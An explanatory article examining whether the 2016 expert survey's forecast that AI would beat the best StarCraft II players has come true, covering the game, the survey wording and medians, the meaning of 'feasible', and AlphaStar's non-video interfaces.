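# Has AI Already Beaten the Best StarCraft Players? Why Forecast AI Tasks Are Hard to Mark as Achieved

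## The 2016 survey question and the game it asks about

In the spring of 2016 a small team of researchers surveyed machine-learning scientists about the future of artificial intelligence. Among other things, they asked when it would be feasible for a machine to beat the best human players of StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game that professionals play in tournaments. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind, won all ten of its matches against two professionals. Yet Levermore (2023), who reviewed the survey's short-term forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, marked the StarCraft task as not done. In the forum discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he later told a commenter that the commenter's sources had changed his opinion on it.

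AlphaStar, a neural network, learned first from a large database of human matches and then by playing against versions of itself (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). DeepMind fielded several versions up to late 2019, with different limits on the program's speed and on what it could see. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reported the company's claim that its software could defeat 99.8% of human players.

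People agree on the match results but still disagree about the forecast. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how the game works and the exact wording of the survey question.

### How StarCraft II is played

Two players start at separate points on a map, each with a main building and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more buildings, better technology and an army. The aim is to destroy the opponent's base. Both players give orders in real time rather than in turns, so a player who stops to think gives the opponent time to build, and a player directing a battle still has to manage an economy elsewhere on the map.

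Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Zerg or Protoss). Each race has its own units, the soldiers, machines and creatures that make up an army, and calls for different strategies. Professionals usually specialise in one race, so a match they play "off-race", with a different one, is weaker evidence of what the best humans can do. No single strategy beats all the others, so much of the skill is in working out what the opponent is building and preparing units that counter it.

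That is hard because each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. The rest is hidden under the "fog of war", where an enemy army can move unseen. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board, a StarCraft player has to send scouts, remember what they found and guess the rest.

The camera is a separate restriction from the fog, which hides places where a player has no units. A human sees the game through a window that shows one part of the map in detail at a time, and has to move it to follow events elsewhere. A program that receives its information some other way may not have this limit but still be subject to the fog.

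Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts the commands a player gives. Korzekwa found that very fast humans can average well over 300 APM for several minutes and pass 600 in five-second bursts. Speed helps in combat, where a player with the smaller army often wins by controlling each unit better. But APM also counts useless commands. When Korzekwa added needless clicks in one of his own matches, he averaged 130 APM, compared with 50 in an ordinary match, and he reported doing about as well in both.

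Outside tournaments, players compete on the ladder, the game's public ranking system, which pairs people of similar skill. Each player has a matchmaking rating (MMR) that works like an Elo rating in chess. It rises with wins and falls with losses, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the share of matches each is expected to win. Players with equal ratings are each expected to win half, so a machine that won half its matches against the best players would in effect have the same rating as them. The top league, Grandmaster, holds the 200 highest-ranked players in each region.

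MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft pros are ready to battle AI* reports that after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading human player at the board game Go in 2016, several experts, including DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, named StarCraft as the next target. The game appealed to researchers partly because it was difficult and partly because its popularity guarantees a supply of extremely strong human opponents. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, announced their joint project in November 2016, about four months after the survey closed, so respondents to the StarCraft question made their forecasts without any public news that a major lab had committed to the task.

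### Who answered, and what they were told

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues in machine learning. The survey was sent to 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, calls the people Grace contacted the world's leading AI scientists, which is a little generous, since the respondents' median career length was six years. They were not selected for knowledge of StarCraft.

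The survey mainly asked when machines would outperform humans at everything. It also asked about 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a bestseller and winning the World Series of Poker. Each respondent saw four milestones, drawn at random. The paper reports 24 respondents for StarCraft, and no milestone had fewer.

*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fullest account of the results, published by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, gives the task as "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time ...". A short description of the game followed, mentioning continuous play, a huge number of possible actions, enemies that are only partly visible, and long-term planning such as preparing a surprise attack.

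The survey also defined a task as "feasible" when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", provided the lab chose to. Respondents were told to "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." They were therefore forecasting when such a lab would be within a year of success if it tried, whether or not any lab was trying.

The question restricts what the machine may look at but not how it learns. The survey did restrict learning in its Go milestone, which required a machine to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. AlphaStar's practice against itself, which for some versions came to the equivalent of centuries of play, is therefore no reason to discount its wins.

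### What the respondents answered

The team put the question in two ways, and each respondent saw only one of them. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, people gave the number of years until the task would be feasible with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Under the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper's supplement has 25 in place of 20, but AI Impacts' tables use 20, as do the occupation questions in the survey itself.) For StarCraft the median answers were these:

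| Framing | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% chance in 2 years (2018) | 50% chance in 5 years (2021) | 90% chance in 10 years (2026) |
| Fixed years | 70% chance within 10 years (2026) | 90% chance within 20 years (2036) | 99% chance within 50 years (2066) |

By either measure, respondents thought StarCraft was one of the easier milestones. Only three of the 32 had an earlier median date for a 50% chance of being achieved: poker, the computer game Angry Birds, and sorting unfamiliar images into classes.

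People asked for years gave a median of 2026 for a 90% chance, while people asked for probabilities gave medians of 70% for 2026 and 90% for 2036. Grace and colleagues point out that the two framings are logically equivalent, since both ask for points on the same probability curve, yet respondents answered them differently on every forecasting question in the survey. AI Impacts reports that asking for probabilities at fixed years usually yields later forecasts. Levermore was less sure of the pattern. He compared ten of the milestones and found later forecasts under fixed years in five, no difference in three and earlier forecasts in two. Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question. If they split about evenly between the framings, each median rests on about a dozen answers, and some of the gap may be chance.

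The ten-year forecast period ended between May and June 2026. Until then, someone who doubted that the task was feasible could say that the forecast still had time to come true. Now the verdict on feasibility determines which group forecast better. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over a set of forecasts; lower is better. If the task was feasible by mid-2026, the fixed-probabilities group's 90% forecast scores 0.01 on this one item and the fixed-years group's 70% forecast scores 0.09. If it was not, the scores are 0.81 and 0.49, and the fixed-years group did better.

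### Why the published paper gives six years

The paper's StarCraft forecast under the heading "median" is 6 years (2022), while the plain median for a 50% chance is 5 years. Both figures come from the same survey but were calculated differently.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, which produced a smooth curve with a probability for every future year. They then averaged the curves of all respondents from both framings and took the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. The plain median of 5 years is the middle answer to a single question, from the fixed-probabilities group only.

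Including the fixed-years group should make the date later. That group never named a year for even odds, but its medians imply one. An exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma curve, can pass very close to both 70% at ten years and 90% at twenty, and such a curve reaches 50% at about 5.9 years. This check is rough because the paper's method uses individual answers rather than medians, and because an average of curves, unlike a median, depends on how late the most sceptical respondents' dates are. Still, a published figure of 6 is about what one would expect.

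A one-year difference hardly affects the verdict, but an omission in the same table of the paper could. The StarCraft entry breaks off after "at least 50" and goes straight on to the description of the game, leaving out the percent sign, the rest of the sentence and the condition about screen video. This probably happened because LaTeX, the typesetting program that most machine-learning papers use, skips the rest of a line after an unescaped percent sign. The respondents did see the condition, since AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, has the sentence in full.

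Readers of the paper alone could not have known this. Press reports left out even more of the forecast's wording. In *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, Lubin wrote that after six years machines would likely "beat us at Starcraft", without mentioning the video, the best players or feasibility. AlphaStar easily passes that version of the test.

### What the wording leaves open

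Resolving a forecast means deciding whether the predicted event happened. Forecasting websites build this step into their questions. In Metaculus' *Will Blizzard announce new content for StarCraft as a response to advances* (2021), 75 forecasters gave a 5% chance that Blizzard would make such an announcement during 2021, and the site resolved the question "No" on 31 December. The question was easy to resolve because it depended on whether a company made an announcement by a fixed date.

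The 2016 survey's StarCraft question came with no judge, test match or list of acceptable evidence, which is understandable in a questionnaire meant to take about 12 minutes. Whoever resolves the forecast has to settle four points that the wording leaves open. Even if each had only two possible readings, there would be sixteen versions of the question.

- *Feasible or demonstrated.* The survey asked what a lab could do within a year. A grader can usually see only what labs have done and made public. As Levermore notes, a task that has happened was certainly feasible, but a feasible task may never happen, because no lab bothers. The paper itself slides between the two: it says that respondents were asked when the milestones would become feasible, and then gives the number they expected "to be reached" within ten years.

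- *Screen video.* AlphaStar did not work from a picture. It received a list of units with their positions and other attributes through a programming link, the raw interface. Korzekwa concluded in 2019 that the forecast had "not yet resolved" for this reason. A year later, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) nonetheless treated high professional play as a level that machines had already passed. The two judgements are compatible, since the 2020 page compares players by their ability to beat one another, a measure on which the source of the machine's information does not count.

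- *Speed.* The StarCraft wording sets no limit on APM or on the precision of commands. The survey's laundry milestone, by contrast, does mention pace, and requires a robot to fold "as well and as fast as" a typical shop employee. On a literal reading, a program that wins because no human hand could keep up with it has beaten the best players. Many StarCraft players would object that such a program had shown quick reactions and little else.

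- *Which players.* "The best human Starcraft 2 players" could mean the world champion, the leading ten professionals or the whole of Grandmaster. The wording is also silent on whether the machine must manage all three races, how many matches make up "50% of the time", and whether opponents may study its habits between matches and come back with a plan.

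## Does "feasible" mean done, or that a lab could do it within a year?

AI Impacts gave respondents a definition of "feasible" in which most phrases make a task easier to count as feasible. "One of the best resourced labs" means that only one of the richest research groups has to be capable of the task, so university teams can fail at it for years without showing that it is infeasible. "Less than a year" limits calendar time but not staff, computers or money. "If they chose to" means that a task can be feasible even if no lab ever attempts it, so respondents had no reason to lower a forecast for a task that seemed too dull or expensive for anyone to bother with.

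The word "implement" is less clear. It could mean building a system from known methods, or it could include inventing the methods during the year. A lab that needs eight months to discover a training method and two more to apply it meets the definition only in the second sense.

Under either meaning, a grader who sees a public success can mark the forecast true. Otherwise, the grader still has to estimate what a rich lab would have achieved if it had tried.

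### Working back from AlphaStar's first wins

If "feasible" means that a lab could do the task within a year, a demonstration also shows that the task was feasible about a year earlier, because the lab was then a year from finishing. The task became feasible even earlier if the lab started late or worked slowly.

On 4 November 2016, Vinyals wrote in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* that DeepMind was "still a long way" from challenging a professional. On 19 December 2018, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5-0, having already beaten his team-mate Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5-0, according to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*. If "feasible" means that a lab could do it within a year, then beating a strong professional under the conditions of those matches was feasible by December 2017 at the latest.

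It is harder to say how much earlier. About 25 months separate the 2016 announcement from the win over MaNa. If DeepMind worked as fast as it could throughout, the task was not feasible in November 2016. But the company spent part of that time on tools for other researchers, which it released in August 2017. David Silver, who co-led AlphaStar with Vinyals, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, an interview from around the time of the ladder results in autumn 2019, that the team had been working on the project for roughly two years. That would put the start of serious work in late 2017, little more than a year before the first wins, and a larger team might have finished within a year.

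The answer also depends on what "implement" means. The training that produced the winning agents took 14 days, so most of the project must have gone into working out what to train. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the ladder results, describes one obstacle. After releasing the tools, the team found that practice against a mixture of an agent's own past strategies did not produce strong players, so it developed a "league" in which some agents exist to expose the weaknesses of others. If "implement" means using known methods, the task arguably became feasible only once the team worked this out, some time between August 2017 and December 2018.

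All of these dates are for an easier task than the one in the survey. The 2018 agents played one race on one map, through the raw interface, and neither opponent was the world's best player. No lab appears to have publicly done the full task, so there is no demonstration to work back from.

### Levermore's substitute rule

In his 2023 review, Levermore replaced the counterfactual by checking whether AI labs had achieved the milestone and publicly disclosed it by one year after the forecast date. The extra year comes from the survey's phrase "less than a year". Because he wrote the review about six and a half years after the survey, he looked at forecasts for the first five and a half. Respondents had given StarCraft a 50% chance of being feasible by 2021, so this rule gave labs until 2022 to show a working system.

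He said the word "feasible" made his judgements harder. He chose not to adjust his count by guessing what labs could achieve in private, and he invited readers with inside knowledge to edit his working. He acknowledged that this rule probably undercounts, because labs may never attempt a feasible task or may succeed at one without disclosing it. A "false" in his table means that he found no public success, but a lab might still have been able to do the task.

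The same rule keeps the survey's ten-year forecasts open past their due date of mid-2026. If a lab's AI beat the best players by mid-2027, that would show the task was feasible in mid-2026.

One reader objected that the rule is stricter than the survey question, which told respondents to ignore whether labs would choose to try, and that it presumably makes the forecasts look worse. Levermore agreed that this was a weakness of his analysis, and of the survey's wording too. But the stricter rule does not always hurt the forecasters. Wrongly marking a task "false" worsens the score of a forecast above 50% and improves the score of one below it. By Levermore's count, respondents had given 24 of the 32 milestones less than a 50% chance by that point.

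### Angry Birds

The Angry Birds milestone best illustrates the problem. In the game, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and the survey question was when a machine would play new levels better than the best humans. Respondents gave median dates of 2018 for a 10% chance, 2020 for 50% and 2022 for 90%. The group that was given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the chance at 90% within ten years, the highest such figure for any of the 32 milestones.

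It had still not been done in 2023. Alexander found that it was the only milestone that had missed the experts' 90% date. No one seems to have claimed a win since, though by 2026 this may only mean that few people are still checking.

People had already tried to build a program that plays Angry Birds at least as well as the best humans. Renz, in *AIBIRDS*, describes an annual competition with that declared goal, first held in 2012, and argued that the problem was very difficult. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) explains that entrants had to solve levels they had never seen, and that a good program would need to combine computer vision, planning and reasoning under uncertainty. Humans remained undefeated that year, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. In 2018 a student team came second among the programs, and University of Bamberg's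 *BamBirds Flying High* describes the coming match against humans as "even tougher".

The survey asked about the best resourced labs, not student teams. When readers asked Levermore about Angry Birds, he said AI had failed at it mostly because no lab had seriously tried. That is plausible, but years of unsuccessful entries also suggest the game is harder than it looks.

He also made a rough guess about what the top labs would have achieved if they had attempted four tasks a year earlier: Angry Birds, laundry folding, Go with a human amount of practice, and Atari games with 20 minutes of practice. StarCraft was not on the list. He put the chance that they would have managed two of the four at 40–50%, but he had thought about it for less than 15 minutes and gave the estimate little weight.

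### How little silence can prove

Suppose a grader is 60% confident that a task is feasible, and then learns that no lab has demonstrated it. How far that confidence should fall depends on how likely a demonstration was in the first place, which depends heavily on whether anyone tries.

Let *p* be the starting probability that the task is feasible, and let *a* be the chance that, if it is, some lab would by now have attempted it, succeeded and published the result. If the task is infeasible, there will be no demonstration. By Bayes' rule, the probability of feasibility after hearing nothing is

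*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 60% and *a* at 5%, this is 0.57 / 0.97, or about 59%, so the grader has learned almost nothing from the silence. If *a* is 50%, the result is about 43%. If *a* is 90%, it is 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13%, and the grader should conclude that the task is probably infeasible.

For Angry Birds, *a* seems to have been low. For StarCraft it depends on the period.

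### Who kept working on StarCraft after 2019

DeepMind, one of the best-resourced labs in the world, worked on StarCraft II until the autumn of 2019. Its best agent, AlphaStar, reached Grandmaster on the ladder but could not beat the world's best player, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. An attempt that falls short is better evidence against feasibility than no attempt. But DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed to make the contest fair, and the survey question has no such limit, so a program without one might have done better.

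DeepMind then told reporters that it considered its benchmark met and had completed the StarCraft II challenge. Its announcement that October ends with hopes of using the techniques in "real-world domains" and does not propose a match against the champion. DeepMind returned to the game in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), but to train agents only on recorded matches. The paper's main result is a 90% win rate against an earlier version of AlphaStar that had learned purely by imitating humans.

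The Chinese technology company Tencent made a more direct attempt. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for 57 days to play one race, Zerg, on one map. The agent won 11-0 and 13-0 against two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 7-0 and 4-1 against two Grandmasters. The project aimed to find out how well AlphaStar's methods work with far less computing power, and the opponents were four invited experts rather than the world's best.

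More recent work mostly uses language models and tests them against the game's built-in opponents. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) reports higher win rates against three levels of the built-in AI. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-6 to set the strategy and a fast model to pick each action. This system won both of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, and lost its one game against the next level up, which can see more than a player should.

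These are low bars compared with beating a professional. DeepMind estimates that the strongest non-cheating opponent, called "Elite" in the game's menu, is about as good as a human in the Gold league, far below Grandmaster. AlphaStar beat it in 95% of games after learning from human matches, before any practice against itself.

Labs may lack interest partly because many researchers think AI has already achieved the task. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) credits AlphaStar with "superhuman performance", at "a prohibitive computational cost". A lab that believes both has little reason to spend money on beating the champion. So *a* has probably been closer to 5% than to 90% for the survey's task since 2019, and the absence of a demonstration should barely change anyone's estimate.

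### Evidence short of a demonstration

Someone who still thinks the task is feasible has to argue from something else. A common argument is that a lab could combine parts that already exist, by adding an image classifier to AlphaStar so that it could play from the screen. But parts that work separately may not work as well together. After the 2018 matches, DeepMind trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. On the company's internal rating, it was almost as strong as the version that didn't have to, yet MaNa beat a prototype that had trained for seven days. One loss by a partly trained agent proves little about what full training would have achieved, but it shows that a rating earned against other programs can be a poor guide to results against a professional.

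Another option is to argue from similar games. Programs had already passed the best humans at chess and Go. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes OpenAI Five as capable of superhuman performance in Dota 2, a team game with many of the same challenges as StarCraft. The writer Gwern argued more generally that almost all the work goes into finding an approach that reaches human level at all, and that passing the best humans then takes much less work. On this view, the gap between a good professional and the champion is small, and more computing power would close it.

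AlphaStar's record gives this argument mixed support. The agents that beat MaNa had trained only one week longer than those that beat TLO, who was playing off-race. The 2019 version improved more slowly at the top. It was in the top 0.5% of players on the European server after 27 days of training and the top 0.15% after 44, but still could not beat the best players. Irpan (2019) pointed out in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* that it had won some games against professionals and lost others, without a long winning streak like the one he credited to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Even the success in Dota 2 fits the survey's definition only narrowly. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) puts OpenAI Five's training at ten months, which would leave a lab less than two months of the year for everything else.

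Cost estimates might show that an attempt was within reach. Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun that the total cost would not be "a shocking number" and that an academic institution could probably match the results if it used its resources well, but *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) calls the computing resources prohibitively expensive for most small labs. This dispute hardly matters for the survey's definition, because the richest labs could clearly afford to repeat a training run that one of them had already paid for.

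Nobody knows how much it would cost to go further, and extrapolating is risky. AlphaStar's final training used 3,072 cores of Google's specialised AI chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores for 44 days. When Han and colleagues copied the method on a system that generated practice data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate, the main agent kept settling on one of two early attacks and stopped developing new strategies. The team needed new techniques to get past this. Since results did not shrink in proportion to the budget, there is no reason to assume that a larger budget would improve them proportionally.

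Easy success at one level can mislead in the same way. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), AI coding agents wrote StarCraft programs from scratch. Within an hour, programs by GPT-6 Astra were winning an average of about 14 of 16 games against the Elite opponent. But the finished programs from those sessions won at most one game in six against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. A session aimed at that opponent produced a program that won all 16 games, so the results depended heavily on which opponent the work targeted. None of these experiments targeted human professionals.

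That leaves expert judgement, which the Angry Birds case shows can be unreliable. Experts can also be too cautious. Alexander notes that researchers surveyed in 2022 put the poker milestone in 2027, although a program had met it in 2019. In a Scientific American story, two experts disagreed about the same StarCraft results. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University said he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game so soon. Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland said that AlphaStar was "not yet even close" to world-champion level and was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Churchill's standard is closer to the survey's, which refers to the "best human" players, but he was judging the system DeepMind had built, while the survey's definition depends on what a lab could have built with up to another year of work.

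## Must the system play from a video of the screen?

The survey's sentence ends with "given a video of the screen", and no version of AlphaStar played from video. Even a grader who reads "feasible" generously has to decide how much this matters. That depends on how much easier AlphaStar's inputs were to play from than video, and on what the phrase was meant to rule out.

### How a program can receive the game

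StarCraft II shows its world in three dimensions from an angle, so distant units look smaller and units can block one another from view. A program that plays from the screen receives this picture as a grid of coloured pixels. Before it can choose a tactic, it has to work out from the pixels where one unit ends and the next begins, and which patch of colour means that a unit is badly damaged.

The research tools that DeepMind and Blizzard released in August 2017 could not yet supply those pixels. Instead, they supplied "feature layers" (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*), a stack of simplified maps that each show one property, such as the type, health or owner of the unit at each point. An agent that uses them never has to recognise a unit by its appearance. The layers show the map from straight above, so a unit keeps the same size wherever it stands. A detailed set covers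 what the camera shows, and a coarse set covers the whole map, like the minimap in the corner of a player's screen. Figures that a player would read off the screen, such as the stock of minerals, arrive as plain numbers. The team tried playing this way and found that 64 by 64 points were enough for a person to pick out and control small units.

The raw interface replaces the picture with a list of every visible unit on the map and its attributes, such as health. The fog of war still applies, but there is no camera, so the program can see events at opposite ends of the map at once. Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2017 that using this interface is "cheating" in comparisons with humans, because it gives the program significant additional information. They had not trained any of their own agents on it.

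They also promised real pixels in a later release, so that researchers could compare learning from pixels with learning from layers. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, a thesis from 2021, lists a "render interface" as one of the tools' three interfaces. So by 2021 at the latest, people could train an agent on the game's picture.

### What AlphaStar received

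DeepMind used the raw interface for AlphaStar, but changed how much of the list the program got.

| Version | What it received | Where it could act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018, against TLO and MaNa | Full details of all visible units on the whole map | Anywhere on the map |
| January 2019, exhibition match | Details of what was on screen, with a camera it had to move | Only within the camera's view |
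| 2019, ladder | Full details of enemy units on camera, and little more than the owner and position of visible enemy units elsewhere | Within the camera's view for some actions, such as building, and anywhere for others |

DeepMind itself described the December agents as "effectively playing with a zoomed out view of the game".

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the ladder version. At each step the program received a list of up to 512 units and other objects, along with a coarse map of 128 by 128 points showing features such as ground height and which areas were in sight.

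AlphaStar's camera restricted it less than a human's does. The paper lists no limit on what AlphaStar knew about its own units when they were off camera. It could select any group of them, wherever they stood, while a human has to set up groups in advance and call them up with a key. Its list of units also included details that a human has to infer or remember, such as how soon a unit can attack again, an enemy unit's armour upgrades, and which units are standing behind others. AlphaStar was worse off in one respect, because it chose targets on a 256 by 256 grid covering the whole map, which is coarser than a player's mouse within the screen.

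Even this looser camera made the agents weaker. In a test of agents that had only imitated human matches, those without a camera beat the game's Elite opponent in 96% of games and those with one in 87%. TLO, who advised the project and is an author of the paper, thought the ladder version "very fair", partly because it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once.

AlphaStar had no mouse or keyboard in any version. To move a unit across the map, a human presses a key, perhaps holds down another to queue the order, and clicks on the destination. AlphaStar sent each order as a single command specifying the type of action, the units to carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. As Korzekwa noted, it could not hit the wrong key or misclick.

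DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had played on the ladder under the "same maps and conditions as human players". The server and maps were the same, but the conditions differed because AlphaStar received a list of units instead of a picture of the screen. When asked in January 2019 whether the team would train an agent on pixels alone, with a physical mouse and keyboard, Vinyals said there were no current plans.

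### What the phrase could mean

On a strict reading, the program may receive only the picture during a match. Korzekwa read it this way when he wrote in September 2019 that the forecast had not yet resolved. The history of StarCraft programs supports him. In 2016, researchers who wrote programs for the original StarCraft normally used a link much like the raw interface, which gave the program information about the units directly. It is hard to see why the survey question would mention a video if that method was acceptable.

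On a looser reading, the phrase is shorthand for a fair contest, in which the program may know only what a person at the screen could know. The survey's description of the game gives this reading some support, since it lists several things that make StarCraft hard but does not mention interpreting the picture. The December 2018 agents fail by this standard because they had the whole map in view, and the ladder version comes close to passing.

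Levermore thought a system could train on more than the video, as long as it used nothing else while playing, which fits the survey's wording. AlphaStar needs that allowance because it learned from recorded matches in the form of unit lists, and during practice the part of the system that estimated who was winning could also use the opponent's view. Even with the allowance, AlphaStar does not meet the strict reading, because it still received unit lists in its matches against people.

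A video also keeps running while the system thinks. An agent that can pause the game between screenshots gets extra thinking time that a StarCraft player never has. But the strict reading also puts the program at a disadvantage, because it gets only the video, while human players also hear alerts through their headphones.

The phrase limits what goes into the program and does not mention a mouse or keyboard. Read literally, it allows a program to watch the video and send its orders by any route. In practice, the video also restricts how the program can give orders, because orders through the raw interface refer to each unit by an identifying number that does not appear in the picture. A program with only the video would have to point at places on the screen, as a player does, or get the numbers from somewhere else and so break the condition. Software can do the pointing, so even a strict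 grader need not require a robot hand. Whether a program that points with perfect accuracy is a fair opponent is part of the dispute over speed.

### Could an image classifier close the gap?

One reader of Levermore's review saw no particular reason why a lab couldn't train an image classifier to turn screen pixels into AlphaStar's inputs. If the reader is right, DeepMind skipped a routine step, and a grader who marks the task "false" because AlphaStar didn't play from video is being pedantic.

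This system would have to find every unit in a crowded battle and record a set of details about each one, repeatedly, while the match ran. That is more than the word "classifier" suggests, because an ordinary image classifier gives a picture one label.

Parts of the form look easy to fill in from video. The player's resources appear on screen as numbers. The coloured dots on the minimap show roughly what AlphaStar knew about enemies outside its camera view. The height of the ground hardly changes during a match, so a program could learn it beforehand.

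Overlapping units are harder to translate, because AlphaStar's list included units that stood behind others, and no single frame shows every unit in a packed army. The translator would have to track the hidden ones using earlier frames and guess when one had died.

Players can see health on the screen but have to select units to get detailed figures, whereas AlphaStar received exact health, shields and energy for every enemy unit on camera at once. *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of StarCraft tests for agents that use images. The language models in these tests receive written descriptions along with the screenshots, because precise numbers "may be unclear from RGB inputs alone". People infer the time until a unit can attack again, so the translator would have to infer it too, or AlphaStar would have to learn to play without it.

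Cloaked units appear on screen only as a faint shimmer. According to Vinyals, AlphaStar's inputs did not include the shimmer at first, and the team later added a signal marking where each cloaked unit is. A translator working from video would have to detect the shimmer itself, which even good players miss when they are busy.

A program that translated the video into game data could not recover what is off the screen. AlphaStar knew the state of its distant bases at all times, while a player has to move the camera to check on them. Moving the camera takes up much of a player's effort. It was the most common action in the 800,000 human matches that Vinyals and colleagues used in 2017, at 43% of the total. A version of AlphaStar that played from the screen would have to use far more of its limited actions to look around, and so would have to learn to play somewhat differently.

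Still, the argument has good points in its favour. Professionals win by looking at the screen, so the picture contains enough information to win. A lab could also make millions of training examples without paying anyone to label them, because the game can produce both the picture and the true list of units for the same moment.

Processing time looks manageable too. The small image networks that Ma and colleagues tested took 8 to 10 milliseconds per decision. They worked on images of 160 by 120 pixels, and an ordinary high-definition screen has 108 times as many pixels, so a real translator would be slower. But on the ladder, AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, then waited 370 milliseconds on average before looking again, and delays of that length would give a rich lab some time for the extra processing.

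Errors are a bigger concern. Suppose that 100 units are on screen and the translator has to read five properties of each. If it gets each property right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will read only about 61% of frames without error. *Where It Breaks* (2026) gives a measured example from a much simpler game. A general image-and-text model, further trained on Pac-Man screenshots, read the entire map correctly in 48.2% of 531 images. Training on maps of several sizes raised this to 75.5%, and further training of its language component raised it to 80.4%. A network built only to read StarCraft screens might do much better. Many errors would do no harm because the next frame would correct them, but an error that recurred in every frame, such as a missing unit at the back of an army, could lose a battle.

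We can only guess how well AlphaStar would play with such a translator. It learned from lists that were always accurate, so a list in which units flicker in and out would be unfamiliar to it. DeepMind could have trained it further on the translator's output, or trained a new agent that used the translator from the start. The camera version gives some support for training a new agent, because it was itself newly trained and played almost as well against other programs as a new agent that DeepMind trained without the camera limit. Researchers could add errors to AlphaStar's list and measure how fast its win rate falls, but no one seems to have published such an experiment.

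In 2019, Korzekwa did not know how hard it would be to add screen input, but people with more expertise in machine learning had given him the impression that it was "not out of reach". That is a reasonable view of the translator alone, but a translator would not be enough to achieve the survey's task. It could at best give AlphaStar the information it already had, and with that information the ladder version still could not beat the best players. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a lab could have built an AlphaStar of about the same strength that played from the screen.

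### What programs have done from images

DeepMind's first published StarCraft II agents used feature layers, a kind of image much easier to read than the screen. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues trained several of them on full matches against the easiest built-in opponent, and none learned to win a single game. The most successful one avoided losing every match by lifting its buildings off the ground, out of the enemy's reach, until the 30-minute limit ended the match in a draw. These agents had no human matches to learn from and no league to practise in, so we can learn little from them about what AlphaStar's methods could do with the same inputs.

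The clearest results from actual screen images come from Ma, Fu and colleagues, and they concern small battles, with no economy to run and no base to build. In the simplest, called "3m", each side has three soldiers. The opponents were the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat and a set of scripted programs. Agents that learned by trial and error from the picture alone, over five million training steps, won at most 27.1% of these battles. Two of the five methods that used only images never won. (The abstract gives the peak as 19.3%, which in the paper's own results belongs to an agent that also received text.)

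Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, did far better without any training on the game. GPT-4o won 81% of the same battles, and three other commercial models won 75 to 79%. But with each screenshot they also received a written account of the battle and a table of every unit's type, position and health, so their results do not count towards the strict condition. They also did worse in harder battles. GPT-4o averaged 30.9% over twelve scenarios, and no model won either of two scenarios that required very precise control, one of them against 64 enemy units. GPT-4o took 2.3 seconds per decision, enough time for a live match to advance about 50 steps.

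Ma and colleagues took the failures on the hardest maps as the true limit of the models of the time. That was a strong claim even then, and much more capable models have come out since, so the zero scores are weak evidence of what a model of late 2026 could do. Speed may be a harder problem to solve, since a model that reasons at length before each move needs more time than StarCraft allows.

Other StarCraft agents of the period also receive more than the screen image or do without it. The agent in *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) controls a single unit in battle and receives a written description and minimap information with each screenshot. *Orak* (2025) has language models play StarCraft II against a built-in opponent, with the game paused while they choose their actions. It reports that the models could make sufficiently accurate decisions from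 text, and that adding images might make their reasoning harder, so a team that wants to win has a practical reason to leave images out.

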